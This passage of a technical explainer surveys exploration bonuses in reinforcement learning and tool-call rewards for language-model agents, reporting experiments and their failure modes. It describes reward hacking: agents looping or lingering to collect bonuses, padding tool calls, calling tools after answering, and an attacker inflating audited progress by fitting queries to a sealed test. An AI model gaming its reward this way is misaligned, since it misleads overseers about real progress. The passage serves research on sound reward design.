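In the waiting example, the agent eventually stops waiting only because it keeps returning to the same state, which increases $\sqrt{N}$ and shrinks the bonus. If every step of waiting led to a new state, $N$ would stay at 1, the bonus would stay at 0.1 and the agent would wait forever. A television showing random images has this effect on a bonus based on exact state counts. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem and usually discuss it in connection with a different bonus, prediction error.

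A prediction-error bonus pays the agent when its model of the environment fails to predict what happens next. The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) computes the error on learned features $\phi$ of each observation instead of on raw pixels:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

The prediction error is large where the agent hasn't yet learned what will happen, but also where outcomes are random and can't be learned. A television showing random images therefore keeps producing a bonus, however many images the model has seen. ICM reduces this problem by training its features to identify which action the agent took, which encourages them to leave out anything the agent doesn't influence. This works less well if the agent can change the channel with a remote control, because its actions then affect the images.

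Random network distillation (RND), the method of Burda and colleagues, computes its bonus from the current observation instead of predicting the future. It passes the observation through a neural network $f$ with fixed, random parameters and trains a second network $\hat f$ to reproduce the output. The bonus is the remaining error, $\lVert \hat f(s) - f(s) \rVert^2$. Because $f$ always gives the same output for the same observation, $\hat f$ can learn to match it, and the error falls on familiar observations. The agent can still earn the bonus by seeking out rare situations that are useless or dangerous. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND agents tend to linger near deadly skulls, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls".

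An entropy bonus rewards the agent for the entropy of its policy, which the agent can maximize by acting at random. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, tested a similar bonus. Their agent had 100 levers, one of which gave a reward of 10 per pull, and it received a bonus of ten times the entropy of its last ten pulls. Pulling the right lever every time gives a reward of 10 per step and no bonus. Cycling through ten different levers, including the right one, gives an average reward of 1 per step and a bonus of 23. The agent found the right lever, but the bonus led it to keep switching to others.

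### Bonuses that cancel out

Designers can avoid the conflict altogether with a bonus of a particular form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, assign each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential at each step:

$$r_{\text{bonus}} = \gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a rollout of $N$ steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

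$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(\gamma \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first step contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so the two cancel. Every other potential between the first and the last cancels in the same way. If the potential is zero once the task has ended, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. If the task never ends, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero, and the result is the same for any bounded potential. The agent's choices don't affect where it starts, so the bonus changes the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy without the bonus is still the best with it.

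In the waiting example, a potential of −2 before finishing adds $0.95 \times (-2) + 2 = 0.1$ to the reward for each step of waiting, as before. But now finishing raises the potential from −2 to 0, which adds 2 to the reward for finishing. Finishing at once is worth 3, while waiting one step first is worth $0.1 + 0.95 \times 3 = 2.95$. The difference is again 0.05 in favour of finishing at once.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates what happens without the cancellation. Each step gives a reward of −1, a step towards the goal adds 3, and reaching the goal gives 100. Going one step forward and one step back then gives a total of $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, so without discounting the agent can collect more than the goal's reward by repeating this loop. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward,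 the step back subtracts 3 and the loop's total is −2. The example is based on a 1998 experiment in which an agent controlling a simulated bicycle received rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and learned to ride in circles.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other bonus that depends only on the step taken can make a worse policy optimal in some environment. But their theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which is what the agent is trying to learn.

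### Novelty in potential form

The theorem does not cover ordinary novelty bonuses because they depend on the agent's history. The bonus for a given step shrinks as the agent repeats it, whereas the theorem requires a fixed potential for each state. A novelty bonus is also never negative, so it never takes back reward it has given the agent.

Forbes and colleagues give the agent the bonus as usual, then subtract the whole amount at the last step of the rollout, scaled up to offset the discounting. They prove that this leaves the best policies unchanged if no bonus depends on later actions. The bonus can still guide the agent early on because the agent takes a long time to connect the subtraction at the end with its much earlier actions. In the key-and-door task, at the highest bonus weight, a version that also subtracts the average bonus from each bonus learned in 1.26 million steps instead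 of 6.07 million, and its final routes were shorter. Without that adjustment, the agent failed at the higher discount factor. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) develops the idea into a family of methods for converting bonuses in this way.

Scaling up the final subtraction to offset discounting becomes a problem in long games. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.1 on the first step of a 1,000-step rollout leads to a final subtraction of about 2,300. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent trained with this method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, with RND as the bonus, never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus one step after the agent received it worked better, but not as well as RND alone.

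They also tried steadily reducing the weight of the bonus to zero by the middle of training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. Once the weight reached zero, the training reward was exactly the task reward, so both had the same best policy. Even so, the agent did not find that policy, or even keep the one it had. The researchers suggest that it did well early on because the usual weight for RND on this game is probably too high, and the schedule passed through better values on its way down.

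Forbes and colleagues propose an alternative that keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and the bonus. It corrects the bonus only when the bonus would make an action that is worse for the task look better overall, or a better one look worse. A version that phases in the correction during training beat plain RND, with 20 runs of each ($p = 0.038$). This version starts gradually because the guarantee assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent doesn't have early in training.

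Lidayan and colleagues instead let the potential depend on everything the agent has experienced in training. If such a potential has an upper limit and never falls, its increases must eventually become negligible, and so must any distortion of the best policy. For the agent with 100 levers, they used the number of different levers tried so far as the potential. The agent tried more levers than it did without a bonus, and kept pulling the right one once it had found it.

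The second experiment shows that a bonus can be safe without being useful. In *Mountain Car*, a standard test problem, a weak car in a valley must first drive up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. When the agent was rewarded directly for its distance from the lowest point, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. Using the current distance as a potential removed that incentive but did not help the agent learn, perhaps because it lost the bonus whenever the car rolled back down. Using the greatest distance reached so far as the potential, with some smoothing, helped the agent reach the goal sooner.

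### Paying for progress on a sealed test

A bonus could also reward the agent for improving its predictions instead of for its prediction errors. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this idea, known as compression progress, in the early 1990s. A noisy television produces large errors but no lasting improvement, so the bonus for watching it should soon disappear. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, work out when that is true.

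They measure the model's prediction loss $\mathcal{E}$ on a sealed audit, a fixed test that the agent cannot choose, alter or inspect. The reward for each update from model $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$ is the fall in this loss, and a rise counts as a negative reward. The sum telescopes:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(\mathcal{E}(\theta_{t-1}) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_t)\big) = \mathcal{E}(\theta_0) - \mathcal{E}(\theta_T)$$

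The total bonus equals the overall drop in the model's loss, whatever happened in between. The loss on random events cannot go below their entropy, so the total bonus from them is limited. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), so if the model starts with a loss of 1 on coin flips, the agent can earn at most 0.31 from them, however long it watches.

A real audit has a limited number of examples, so its score differs from the true loss. If the difference is at most $\Delta$ for every model the agent could reach, the total reward can exceed the true improvement by at most $2\Delta$, because the total depends only on the first and last scores. This limit does not grow with the length of training, but it can be large. For 1,000 possible models, 512 examples and 95% confidence, the general formula gives a limit of about 0.94 with the loss scale used in the experiments,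 which is more than the true improvement of about 0.73 in one of them. Mittal and Gupta acknowledge that the formula is loose and that it becomes useless for a network large enough to memorise the audit.

The guarantee also depends on each part of the definition. Their tests removed one part at a time.

| Change to the method | Apparent progress | True progress |
|---|---|---|
| Reward improvements but ignore losses | 1.42 | −0.07 |
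| Measure progress on data the agent selects | 29 to 30 | 0.72 to 0.74 |
| Train on the audit itself (24 examples) | 2.39 | −1.50 |

In the first case, the model can repeatedly forget and relearn the same thing, earning a reward each time it relearns. Even when the agent sees only its scores, it can gradually fit itself to the audit. With 8,000 queries to an audit of 200 examples, an attacker inflated the apparent progress by 3.24, about twice the allowance of 1.64. Rounding the published scores stopped this attack.

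Both results rest on telescoping sums, but only the potential-based bonus is sure not to compete with the task, because it adds the same total whatever the agent does. The total for audited progress depends on what the agent learns. If the agent in the waiting example could earn 0.5 by improving its predictions, it might still gain from waiting up to 13 steps, but no longer. The audit is also a proxy, and better predictions on it may have little to do with the task. Mittal and Gupta say that their guarantee does not establish that an agent is safe.

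### Whether bonuses help beyond a few hard games

Early successes on *Montezuma's Revenge* were hard to interpret because researchers often changed the learning algorithm, the amount of training and the bonus at the same time. *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared several bonuses on 60 Atari games, using the same learning algorithm for each. The baseline was $\epsilon$-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action it rates highest.

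On *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND and two kinds of pseudo-count reached about 5,000 points, far above the baseline, while ICM beat it only slightly. The newer RND had no advantage over pseudo-counts. On six other games that researchers had classed as hard to explore, the bonuses brought no visible improvement, and on one of them, *Gravitar*, the baseline did clearly better. Across the full set of games, gains on some roughly offset losses on others.

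Taïga and colleagues tested two possible explanations for the bonuses' poor results. Researchers usually tune a bonus's settings on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which might cause too much exploration in other games, but tuning on five easier games did not change the conclusion. The bonuses also did no better on the hard games with five times as much training. A stronger learning algorithm may explain part of the result, since it allowed the baseline to learn games that earlier agents could not.

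Newer evidence is mixed and narrower. The improvement over RND that Forbes and colleagues report comes from *Montezuma's Revenge* alone, and Taïga and colleagues found that results on that game did not predict results on other games well. Mittal and Gupta compared bonuses as ways to choose training material. At each step, an algorithm picked one of 32 types of grid puzzle for a model to train on. Eight of the types were pure noise, the equivalent of the television. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

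| Guide to the choice of puzzles | Accuracy | Share of training spent on noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable puzzles only | 39.1% | 0% |
| Audited progress | 38.7% | 21.9% |
| None (uniform choice) | 37.6% | 25.0% |
| RND | 37.1% | 25.1% |
| ICM | 34.7% | 17.9% |
| Prediction error | 33.8% | 50.4% |

All three established bonuses did worse than choosing uniformly, though RND only slightly. With prediction error, the agent spent half of its training on noise, as the television problem predicts. With ICM, it spent less on noise than with any other bonus, including audited progress, but still finished about three percentage points below uniform choice. Every puzzle in this test was available from the start, whereas bonuses have helped most when the agent has to get past a locked door or reach a distant room.

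## Tool calls as a reward and as a measure of exploration

Unlike novelty bonuses, which shrink as a situation becomes familiar, SPEAR's tool-call reward is the same for the agent's thousandth program as for its first, and only the schedule ends the reward. The reward also addresses a narrower problem than finding distant rooms in a game. A mathematics agent can call the interpreter at any time, but its early programs fail so often that training on the outcome reward leads it to stop using the interpreter.

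### What a call is worth

For a correctly formatted rollout with $n$ valid tool-call turns, *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* defines the reward as

$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \mu \min(1,\ 0.1\,n) + 0.1$$

The outcome reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, $\mu$ is the weight that falls during training, and the last 0.1 is for the formatting. At full bonus ($\mu = 1$), the totals are:

| Result | No calls | Ten calls |
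|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Wrong answer | −0.9 | 0.1 |

The bonus cannot exceed 1, which is half the difference between the rewards for success and failure, so a right answer without calls still earns more than a wrong answer with ten. But training maximises the policy's average reward, and calls can make up for lost accuracy there. At full bonus, each call up to the tenth adds as much to the average as 5 percentage points of success rate. A policy that makes ten calls and solves 30% of its problems earns 0.7 on average, while a policy that makes no calls and solves 75% earns only 0.6.

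Early in training, it is useful that each tool call earns as much reward as 5 points of accuracy. Before it had any practice, Qwen3-32B scored 37 points lower with the interpreter than without it. Four calls per rollout would offset 20 points of such a loss and eight would offset all of it, so the agent has a reason to keep writing programs while it is still bad at it. Once the agent can code, the same reward becomes a problem, because a habit that lowers accuracy by 4 points per extra call still increases the total reward. The cap gives limited protection because, in the mathematics runs with the shorter length limit, the agent had at most eight turns, too few to reach the point where further calls stop adding reward.

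### Groups in which every attempt fails

On hard problems, all the rollouts in a group may give a wrong answer. If they have correct formatting and at most ten calls each, rollout $i$ earns $-0.9 + 0.1\mu n_i$. SPEAR subtracts the group's mean, which leaves

$$A_i = 0.1\,\mu\,(n_i - \bar{n})$$

where $\bar{n}$ is the average number of calls. The outcome reward has cancelled out, and only the number of calls separates one rollout from another. Suppose that four failed rollouts make 0, 2, 4 and 10 calls. At full bonus their advantages are −0.4, −0.2, 0 and 0.6. The update therefore strengthens everything in the rollout with ten calls, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. It weakens the rollout without calls even if that one came closest to a solution.

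The agent learns from such a group to call the tool, but learns nothing about how to solve the problem. This may still be better than using the outcome reward alone, which would teach it nothing, because more calls give the agent more chances to write a program that works. But the formula is the same for a group in which every attempt succeeds, so the bonus also teaches the agent to add calls to problems it can already solve.

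SPEAR's omission of the standard deviation turns out to matter here. Ordinary GRPO would divide each advantage by the spread of the rewards, which is $0.1\,\mu\,\sigma_n$ if $\sigma_n$ is the standard deviation of the number of calls. The weight $\mu$ then cancels as well:

$$A_i = \frac{n_i - \bar{n}}{\sigma_n}$$

In the example, the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60 whether $\mu$ is 1 or 0.01. If a designer added a decaying bonus to ordinary GRPO, the decay would hardly weaken the bonus's effect on these groups until the bonus was almost exactly zero.

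As a further safeguard, SPEAR discards the quarter of groups whose rewards vary least. The rewards in the example have a standard deviation of 0.37 at full bonus, compared with 1 for a group with equal numbers of right and wrong answers and the same number of calls in each answer. Groups without a right answer are therefore among the most likely to be discarded, particularly as $\mu$ falls. But if they make up more than a quarter of all groups, some of them stay in the update.

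### Three versions of the reward

Qin and colleagues compared three versions of the reward on Qwen2.5-32B, an older model than Qwen3. Two of them led to the failures described earlier. Without a tool-call reward, the agent stopped writing code, and with a constant one, it made so many calls that it had no room left to answer. With the decaying reward, the agent kept its new skill and the number of turns did not grow uncontrollably.

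The agent that stopped writing code had received advice on how to fix its programs. The interpreter in these experiments adds a hint to its output when a program crashes, and a reminder when the agent seems to have forgotten to print the result.

A standard setting may have made the constant reward look worse than necessary. SPEAR's baseline excludes rollouts that exceed the length limit from the update, to avoid punishing the agent merely for reasoning at length. If the run with the constant reward used the same setting, an agent that filled its context with calls would have escaped the direct penalty for never answering. The comparison also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the decay and how much from giving less reward overall. A constant bonus at a fifth of the weight might have avoided both problems.

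### What the reward added to the final scores

SPEAR's second component is self-imitation, which stores up to 2,048 rollouts that did better than their group's average and trains the agent on them again. To measure what the tool-call reward adds, Qin and colleagues trained some agents with self-imitation alone and others with both components.

On AIME, the reward raised scores in all eight comparisons (two models, two length limits and two years of the competition), by 0.5 to 5.0 percentage points. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so a gain of about 3 points amounts to reliably solving one more problem.

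The results were less uniform in two simulated environments. In ALFWorld, an agent carries out household tasks described in text, such as heating an object and putting it away. In WebShop, it must find and buy a suitable product in an online shop with more than a million items. Some runs used GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also estimates advantages for individual steps. The table gives success rates.

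| Environment | Model and algorithm | Self-imitation only | With tool-call reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 1.5B, GRPO | 77.3% | 88.9% |
| ALFWorld | 1.5B, GiGPO | 90.6% | 91.2% |
| ALFWorld | 7B, GiGPO | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| WebShop | 1.5B, GRPO | 74.2% | 77.5% |
| WebShop | 1.5B, GiGPO | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| WebShop | 7B, GiGPO | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The weakest combination in ALFWorld gained the most, while the 7B model in WebShop lost 3.7 points. Qin and colleagues suggest that such exceptions depend on the task and the algorithm, and advise designers to try different combinations. They also recommend a very short bonus period for models that already use their tools well.

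Another possible reason is that every action in ALFWorld and WebShop is a tool call, whether it opens a cupboard or clicks a button, whereas a mathematics agent can choose between a program and plain text. The reward therefore increases with episode length, up to ten actions. This could help a weak agent that gives up too early but distract a competent one. In one purchase that Qin and colleagues reproduce, the trained agent needed only one search and four clicks. Five unnecessary extra clicks would have added 0.5 to its reward with the bonus at its full value.

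The two components can also interfere, because self-imitation selects rollouts by total reward, including the bonus. Suppose that 15% of rollouts succeed and the average rollout makes two calls. At full bonus, the average reward is then −0.4, and a failed rollout with six calls earns −0.3. If its own group did no better than average, this failure counts as a good example to imitate. SPEAR limits the damage by slowly raising the weight of stored rollouts from zero, so that imitation has little influence while the bonus is high.

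Even without the tool-call reward, self-imitation slightly lowered the AIME 2024 score in all four settings. Qin and colleagues link this to imitating rollouts with many tool calls, which rapidly increased the number of turns and destabilised training. An agent can therefore learn to overuse a tool without being rewarded for using it, if the rollouts it imitates contain many calls.

### More calls without more exploration

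Qin and colleagues mention the number of tool calls and the task completion rate as possible guides for future schedules, since frequent calls often indicate that the agent is exploring its environment. They warn that such metrics may be deceptive and that if the stimulus to explore ends too early, the agent could be left with an inferior policy.

The word "exploration" is ambiguous here. Within a rollout, it means gathering information about the problem at hand, which a tool call does. Over the course of training, it means trying different behaviours to find out which work. An agent that makes the same kind of call thousands of times explores only in the first sense.

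SPEAR's results show that the number of tool calls can reveal little about how well an agent performs or what it uses the tool for. Under the longer length limit, the trained Qwen2.5 agent made 7.1 calls per problem and scored 71.0% on AIME 2024, while the trained Qwen3 agent made 4.4 calls and scored 85.6%. Qwen3 had mostly learned to reason in text and used the interpreter to check its work. The count also doesn't distinguish between programs with different purposes, and those purposes changed during training. When Qin and colleagues had a language model classify the programs, they found mainly basic calculation before training and more attempts to find and verify solutions afterwards.

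Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) ran a more direct test in *Diversity Over Frequency*. They trained Mini-o3, a 7-billion-parameter model that could already zoom in on parts of an image, to answer questions about the three-dimensional layout of a scene. A typical question is which of two objects a person is facing. The training set had 1,200 questions and the test had 5,250, with eight attempts at each. Before this training, the model answered 54.5% of the test correctly. At the start of training, it used zoom in about 20% of its rollouts.

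| Training | Rollouts with a tool call at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | about 2% | 59.2% |
| Tools banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for tool use | 100% | 59.9% |
| Entropy regularisation | about 3% | 62.9% |
| Tools banned, entropy regularisation | 0% | 57.8% |

With the outcome reward alone, the agent almost stopped using the tool while its accuracy rose. SPEAR's mathematics agent had also abandoned its tool, but in that case it was a training failure. Tool calls can therefore fall either when an agent fails to learn a skill or when it is improving steadily.

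The ban suggests the zoom tool was of some use before the agent stopped using it. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which supports a building during construction and then comes down. But the ban alone is weak evidence, because sampling error on a test of this size is about 0.7 points for each figure, so a difference of 1.1 points could easily be chance.

The bonus in this experiment was more conservative than SPEAR's. An agent earned it only by using the tool at least once and answering correctly, so a group of wrong answers gave no training signal about tool use. In a group of correct answers, the rewards differed only by whether a rollout used the tool. If two of four correct rollouts use the tool and earn a bonus $\lambda$, the mean reward is $1 + \lambda/2$ and the standard deviation is $\lambda/2$. The two rollouts that used the tool have an advantage of 1 and the other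 two have an advantage of −1, however small the bonus. Without the bonus, the algorithm would have discarded this group because all its rewards were equal.

Tool use rose to 100%, but final accuracy was only 0.7 points higher than in the run with the outcome reward alone. Kim and colleagues also tried a bonus that shrinks to zero as tool use on a question approaches a target rate, with a penalty for too many calls. Tool use still came close to 100% within 20 steps, and accuracy again improved little.

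To find out why, they had the agents from step 40 of training attempt each training question 50 times. They measured the overlap between every pair of zoomed-in regions on the same image by dividing the area the regions shared by the total area they covered. The average was 0.554 for the agent with only the outcome reward and 0.557 for the agent with the bonus. The agent with the bonus zoomed in about three times as often, but its regions overlapped just as much. In the question about what a man is facing, for example, the agent without entropy regularisation kept returning to the man and neglected the objects around him. The text the agents wrote before zooming in also became more repetitive in both runs.

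Entropy regularisation worked differently. It added the average entropy of the agent's tokens to the training objective, with a coefficient that depended on the current entropy $H$:

$$\lambda = 0.03 \max(0,\ 0.9 - H)$$

The coefficient is 0.012 at an entropy of 0.5 and zero at 0.9 or above. In preliminary runs with a fixed coefficient, small values had no effect, while large ones led to repetitive loops and answers in mixed languages. With the adaptive rule, the average overlap between regions fell to 0.494, the regions stayed as relevant to the question as before, and accuracy reached 62.9%. Final tool use was about as low as with the outcome reward alone.

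Kim and colleagues report the best score during the run for entropy regularisation but the final score for the outcome reward alone, which somewhat favours their method. Still, the gain of 3.7 points is too large to attribute to sampling error. It did not appear when they banned the tool, so random variation in the agent's text was apparently not enough, and the agent needed something useful to vary. Accuracy still reached 62.5% when they applied entropy regularisation for only the first 60 of about 100 steps. Most of the benefit therefore remained after the incentive to explore ended, at least when that incentive had first produced varied behaviour.

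On questions about medical images, with a different model and a wider set of tools, the three methods ranked in the same order. The outcome reward alone led to 46.3% accuracy, the tool bonus to 47.2% and entropy regularisation to 48.8%. On a separate test of depth perception, the tool bonus did worst. The model scored 77.6% before this training, and its score fell to 76.7% with the outcome reward alone and to 74.5% with the tool bonus, but rose to 78.8% with entropy regularisation.

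### Paying for what a call achieves

Designers can also tie the reward to the results of the calls. Tian, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, built training environments in which each task consists of $n$ sub-tasks with known answers. If the agent solves $\hat{n}$ of them with $c$ calls, its recall is $\hat{n}/n$ and its precision is $\hat{n}/c$. Recall measures how much of the task the agent completed, and precision how much each call achieved. *ASTRA* rewards the agent with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

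$$F_1 = \frac{2\hat{n}}{n + c}$$

For a task with five sub-tasks, the three measures lead to very different incentives.

| Behaviour | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 call, 1 sub-task solved | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 6 calls, 4 sub-tasks solved | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 20 calls, 5 sub-tasks solved | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Tian and colleagues trained otherwise identical agents on each measure. Under recall alone, extra calls carried no penalty, and the agent made more and more of them until training collapsed. Under precision alone, the agent made very few calls, because one successful call is enough for a perfect score and any further call could only lower it. That run also collapsed, though later. Only the F1 run remained stable.

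This is because, under F1, another call raises the expected reward if its chance of solving a further sub-task is greater than $\hat{n}/(n+c)$, which is half the current score. Before the first success this threshold is zero, so the agent can try its tools without lowering its reward. With four sub-tasks solved in six calls, the threshold is 36%. It thus rises with the agent's success on the task, without any schedule. Unlike SPEAR's reward, F1 gives no credit for calls in a group where no rollout solves anything, since all the rewards are zero. *ASTRA* instead teaches basic tool use beforehand, through supervised training on examples.

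The agent also had to learn which calls to avoid. Tian and colleagues added irrelevant tools to each task, some of them similar to the right ones, and performance was worst when they left these out. An agent that sees only useful tools gets little practice rejecting bad ones. With the full method, the 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of multi-turn tool use rose from 52.1% after supervised training to 64.3% after reinforcement learning. Its average number of steps per sub-task was 3.1 both times, so a designer who watched only that number would have missed the improvement.

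This reward takes a lot of work to set up, because someone has to know the answer to every sub-task. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) used information about the tools themselves, which is easier to get. Their agents could zoom in on an image, rotate or flip it, and draw points or lines on it. If the researchers had rotated a document, for instance, they knew which rotation would turn it back.

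The method, ToolsRL, has two training stages of 200 steps each. In the first, the reward depends only on how accurately the agent uses the tools. In the second, it depends on the final answer and the format, and the agent can choose whether to use the tools. The table compares ToolsRL with other ways of training the same model, with scores out of 100 on documents that were often rotated or flipped, on very high-resolution images and on charts.

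| Training | Documents | High-resolution images | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 83.8 | 31.7 |
| Answer reward only | 62.6 | 92.2 | 37.6 |
| Answer reward plus bonus for tool use | 71.1 | 84.3 | 35.2 |
| Answer and tool-accuracy rewards together | 58.1 | 87.8 | 35.9 |
| Tool-accuracy reward first, then answer reward | 77.3 | 91.2 | 38.8 |

The bonus for tool use was the same type that Kim and colleagues used. It helped with documents, where the agent often had to rotate the image to read it, but on high-resolution images it removed nearly all the gain from the answer reward. Dong and colleagues found that agents given this bonus often wrote their answer before using the tools. Tool calls made after the answer count towards the bonus and any measure of tool use, but cannot have influenced the answer.

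Rewarding accurate tool use and correct answers at the same time did not solve the problem, since the agent often fell back on reasoning in text. Separating the two goals into stages worked better, although the second stage also gave the agent more training. In the first stage, half of the tool reward is for the best tool use anywhere in the rollout, which encourages the agent to try things. The other half depends only on the image that the agent names in its answer, so the agent has to identify which of its calls was useful. The final score on documents was 60.3 with the first half alone, 65.4 with the second half alone, and 77.3 with both.

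Two further experiments by Dong and colleagues show that improvement can accompany either more tool calls or fewer. For zooming, they reduced the penalty for including too much of the image to a tenth of the penalty for missing part of the target. A crop that contains the whole target plus unnecessary area nine times the target's area then scores 0.69 instead of 0.18, so a rough first look becomes worthwhile. The agent's average number of calls rose from 2.1 to 3.2, and its accuracy on a visual search test rose from 42.9% to 46.3%.

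For rotation, they removed already upright images from the first stage, because the agent had learned to pick these instead of correcting the others. The agent's score on documents improved from 67.1 to 79.4, while the average number of tool calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3.

### When fewer calls are better

An agent may also keep gathering information long after it has enough. In *JET*, Choi, Han and Lee (2026) studied agents that answer questions about large codebases by searching and reading files. They forced the agents to answer after every step and had a language model grade each answer. On average, the grades levelled off while many agents were still making tool calls. In one case, the agent's answer after three calls was better than the one it gave after 26 more.

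Choi and colleagues used these grades to train agents to stop sooner. They cut each example at the earliest step with the highest average grade and added a short explanation of why the agent now had enough information. They then trained the agent to imitate the shortened examples, giving extra weight to the explanation. This is supervised learning, so it involved no reward for tool use. The table shows the results for examples taken from the agent's own attempts. The maximum score is 50 on SWE-QA-Pro and 100 on SWE-QA.

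| Model and test | Calls before | Calls after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro | 18.1 | 12.2 | 30.9 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, SWE-QA | 19.6 | 13.2 | 36.5 | 36.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA-Pro | 14.7 | 12.9 | 35.8 | 34.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B, SWE-QA | 14.7 | 13.1 | 46.3 | 46.0 |

The agents made 11% to 33% fewer calls and lost at most about one point. A schedule that treated calls as a sign of exploration would have counted this drop in calls as a loss, although most of the missing calls had contributed little to the answers.

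However, making fewer calls sometimes lowered the score. Ordinary training on examples from a stronger model raised Qwen3's score on SWE-QA from 36.5 to 52.8 and its calls from 19.6 to 22.2. When trained on shortened versions of the same examples, the agent made only 15.9 calls but scored 47.5. Ministral did better with the shortened examples, partly because the full ones had taught it to search until it reached the limit of 30 steps, after which it sometimes failed to give a valid answer. Choi and colleagues trained each agent only once and tested only models of this size, so the exact trade-off between calls and quality may differ in other training runs or for models of other sizes.

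The right stopping point for an agent also varies from question to question. When Choi and colleagues cut every example in half instead of looking for the best step, Ministral made only 6.8 calls on SWE-QA-Pro, but its score dropped from 35.8 to 29.7.

Searching persistently helps with some questions. Qin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to answer factual questions with a search engine, and it made about 14 searches per question. It scored 3 to 10 points higher than an earlier method, Search-R1, on four sets of questions that require several facts, but 4 to 5 points lower on two of the three sets that require only one. A less exact search index may account for part of that loss.

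## What a rising success rate does not show

The success rate is an imperfect guide to whether an agent still needs to explore, because it averages over tasks, depends on how randomly the agent is acting at the time, and counts any result the checker accepts as a success. Designers may still prefer it to the number of tool calls, which is a poor guide, because the success rate at least measures results.

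### Coverage and pass@k

Suppose one agent solves each of ten tasks 30% of the time, while another always solves four of the tasks and never solves the other six. Their overall success rates are 30% and 40%. A designer who compares only these figures will choose the agent that never solves six of the tasks.

The difference shows up in pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ rollouts on a task succeeds. For a task with success probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, so pass@1 is the ordinary success rate.

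| Agent | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task 30% of the time | 30% | 51% | 76% | 99.7% |
| Always solves four tasks, never the rest | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw $n$ rollouts, count the $c$ successes, and work out what share of all possible selections of $k$ rollouts contains a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

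With one success in four rollouts, for example, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so pass@2 is 50%.

Coverage also determines what an agent can still learn. With 16 rollouts per task, the agent that solves each task 30% of the time almost always has at least one success for GRPO to reinforce. The other agent's rollouts on any one task all succeed or all fail, so it learns nothing more from any of the ten tasks.

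Training for a high success rate can make an agent more reliable but reduce its coverage, because a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every task. Pass@k measures coverage as the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. A small increase in a task's success rate $p$ raises pass@k by about $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ times as much. For $k = 16$, this factor is 13.8 on a task the agent solves 1% of the time and 0.08 on one it solves 30% of the time. Coverage therefore depends mostly on tasks the agent almost never solves. But at a 1% success rate, 85% of groups of 16 attempts contain no success to reinforce.

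### Whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning with an automatic checker. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models (the same models before this training) caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of undergraduate science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. During one training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

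Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The base model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this was checked on only two problems. Six training algorithms gave similar results, and raising the number of rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 helped only slightly. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, did expand the range of problems the model could solve.

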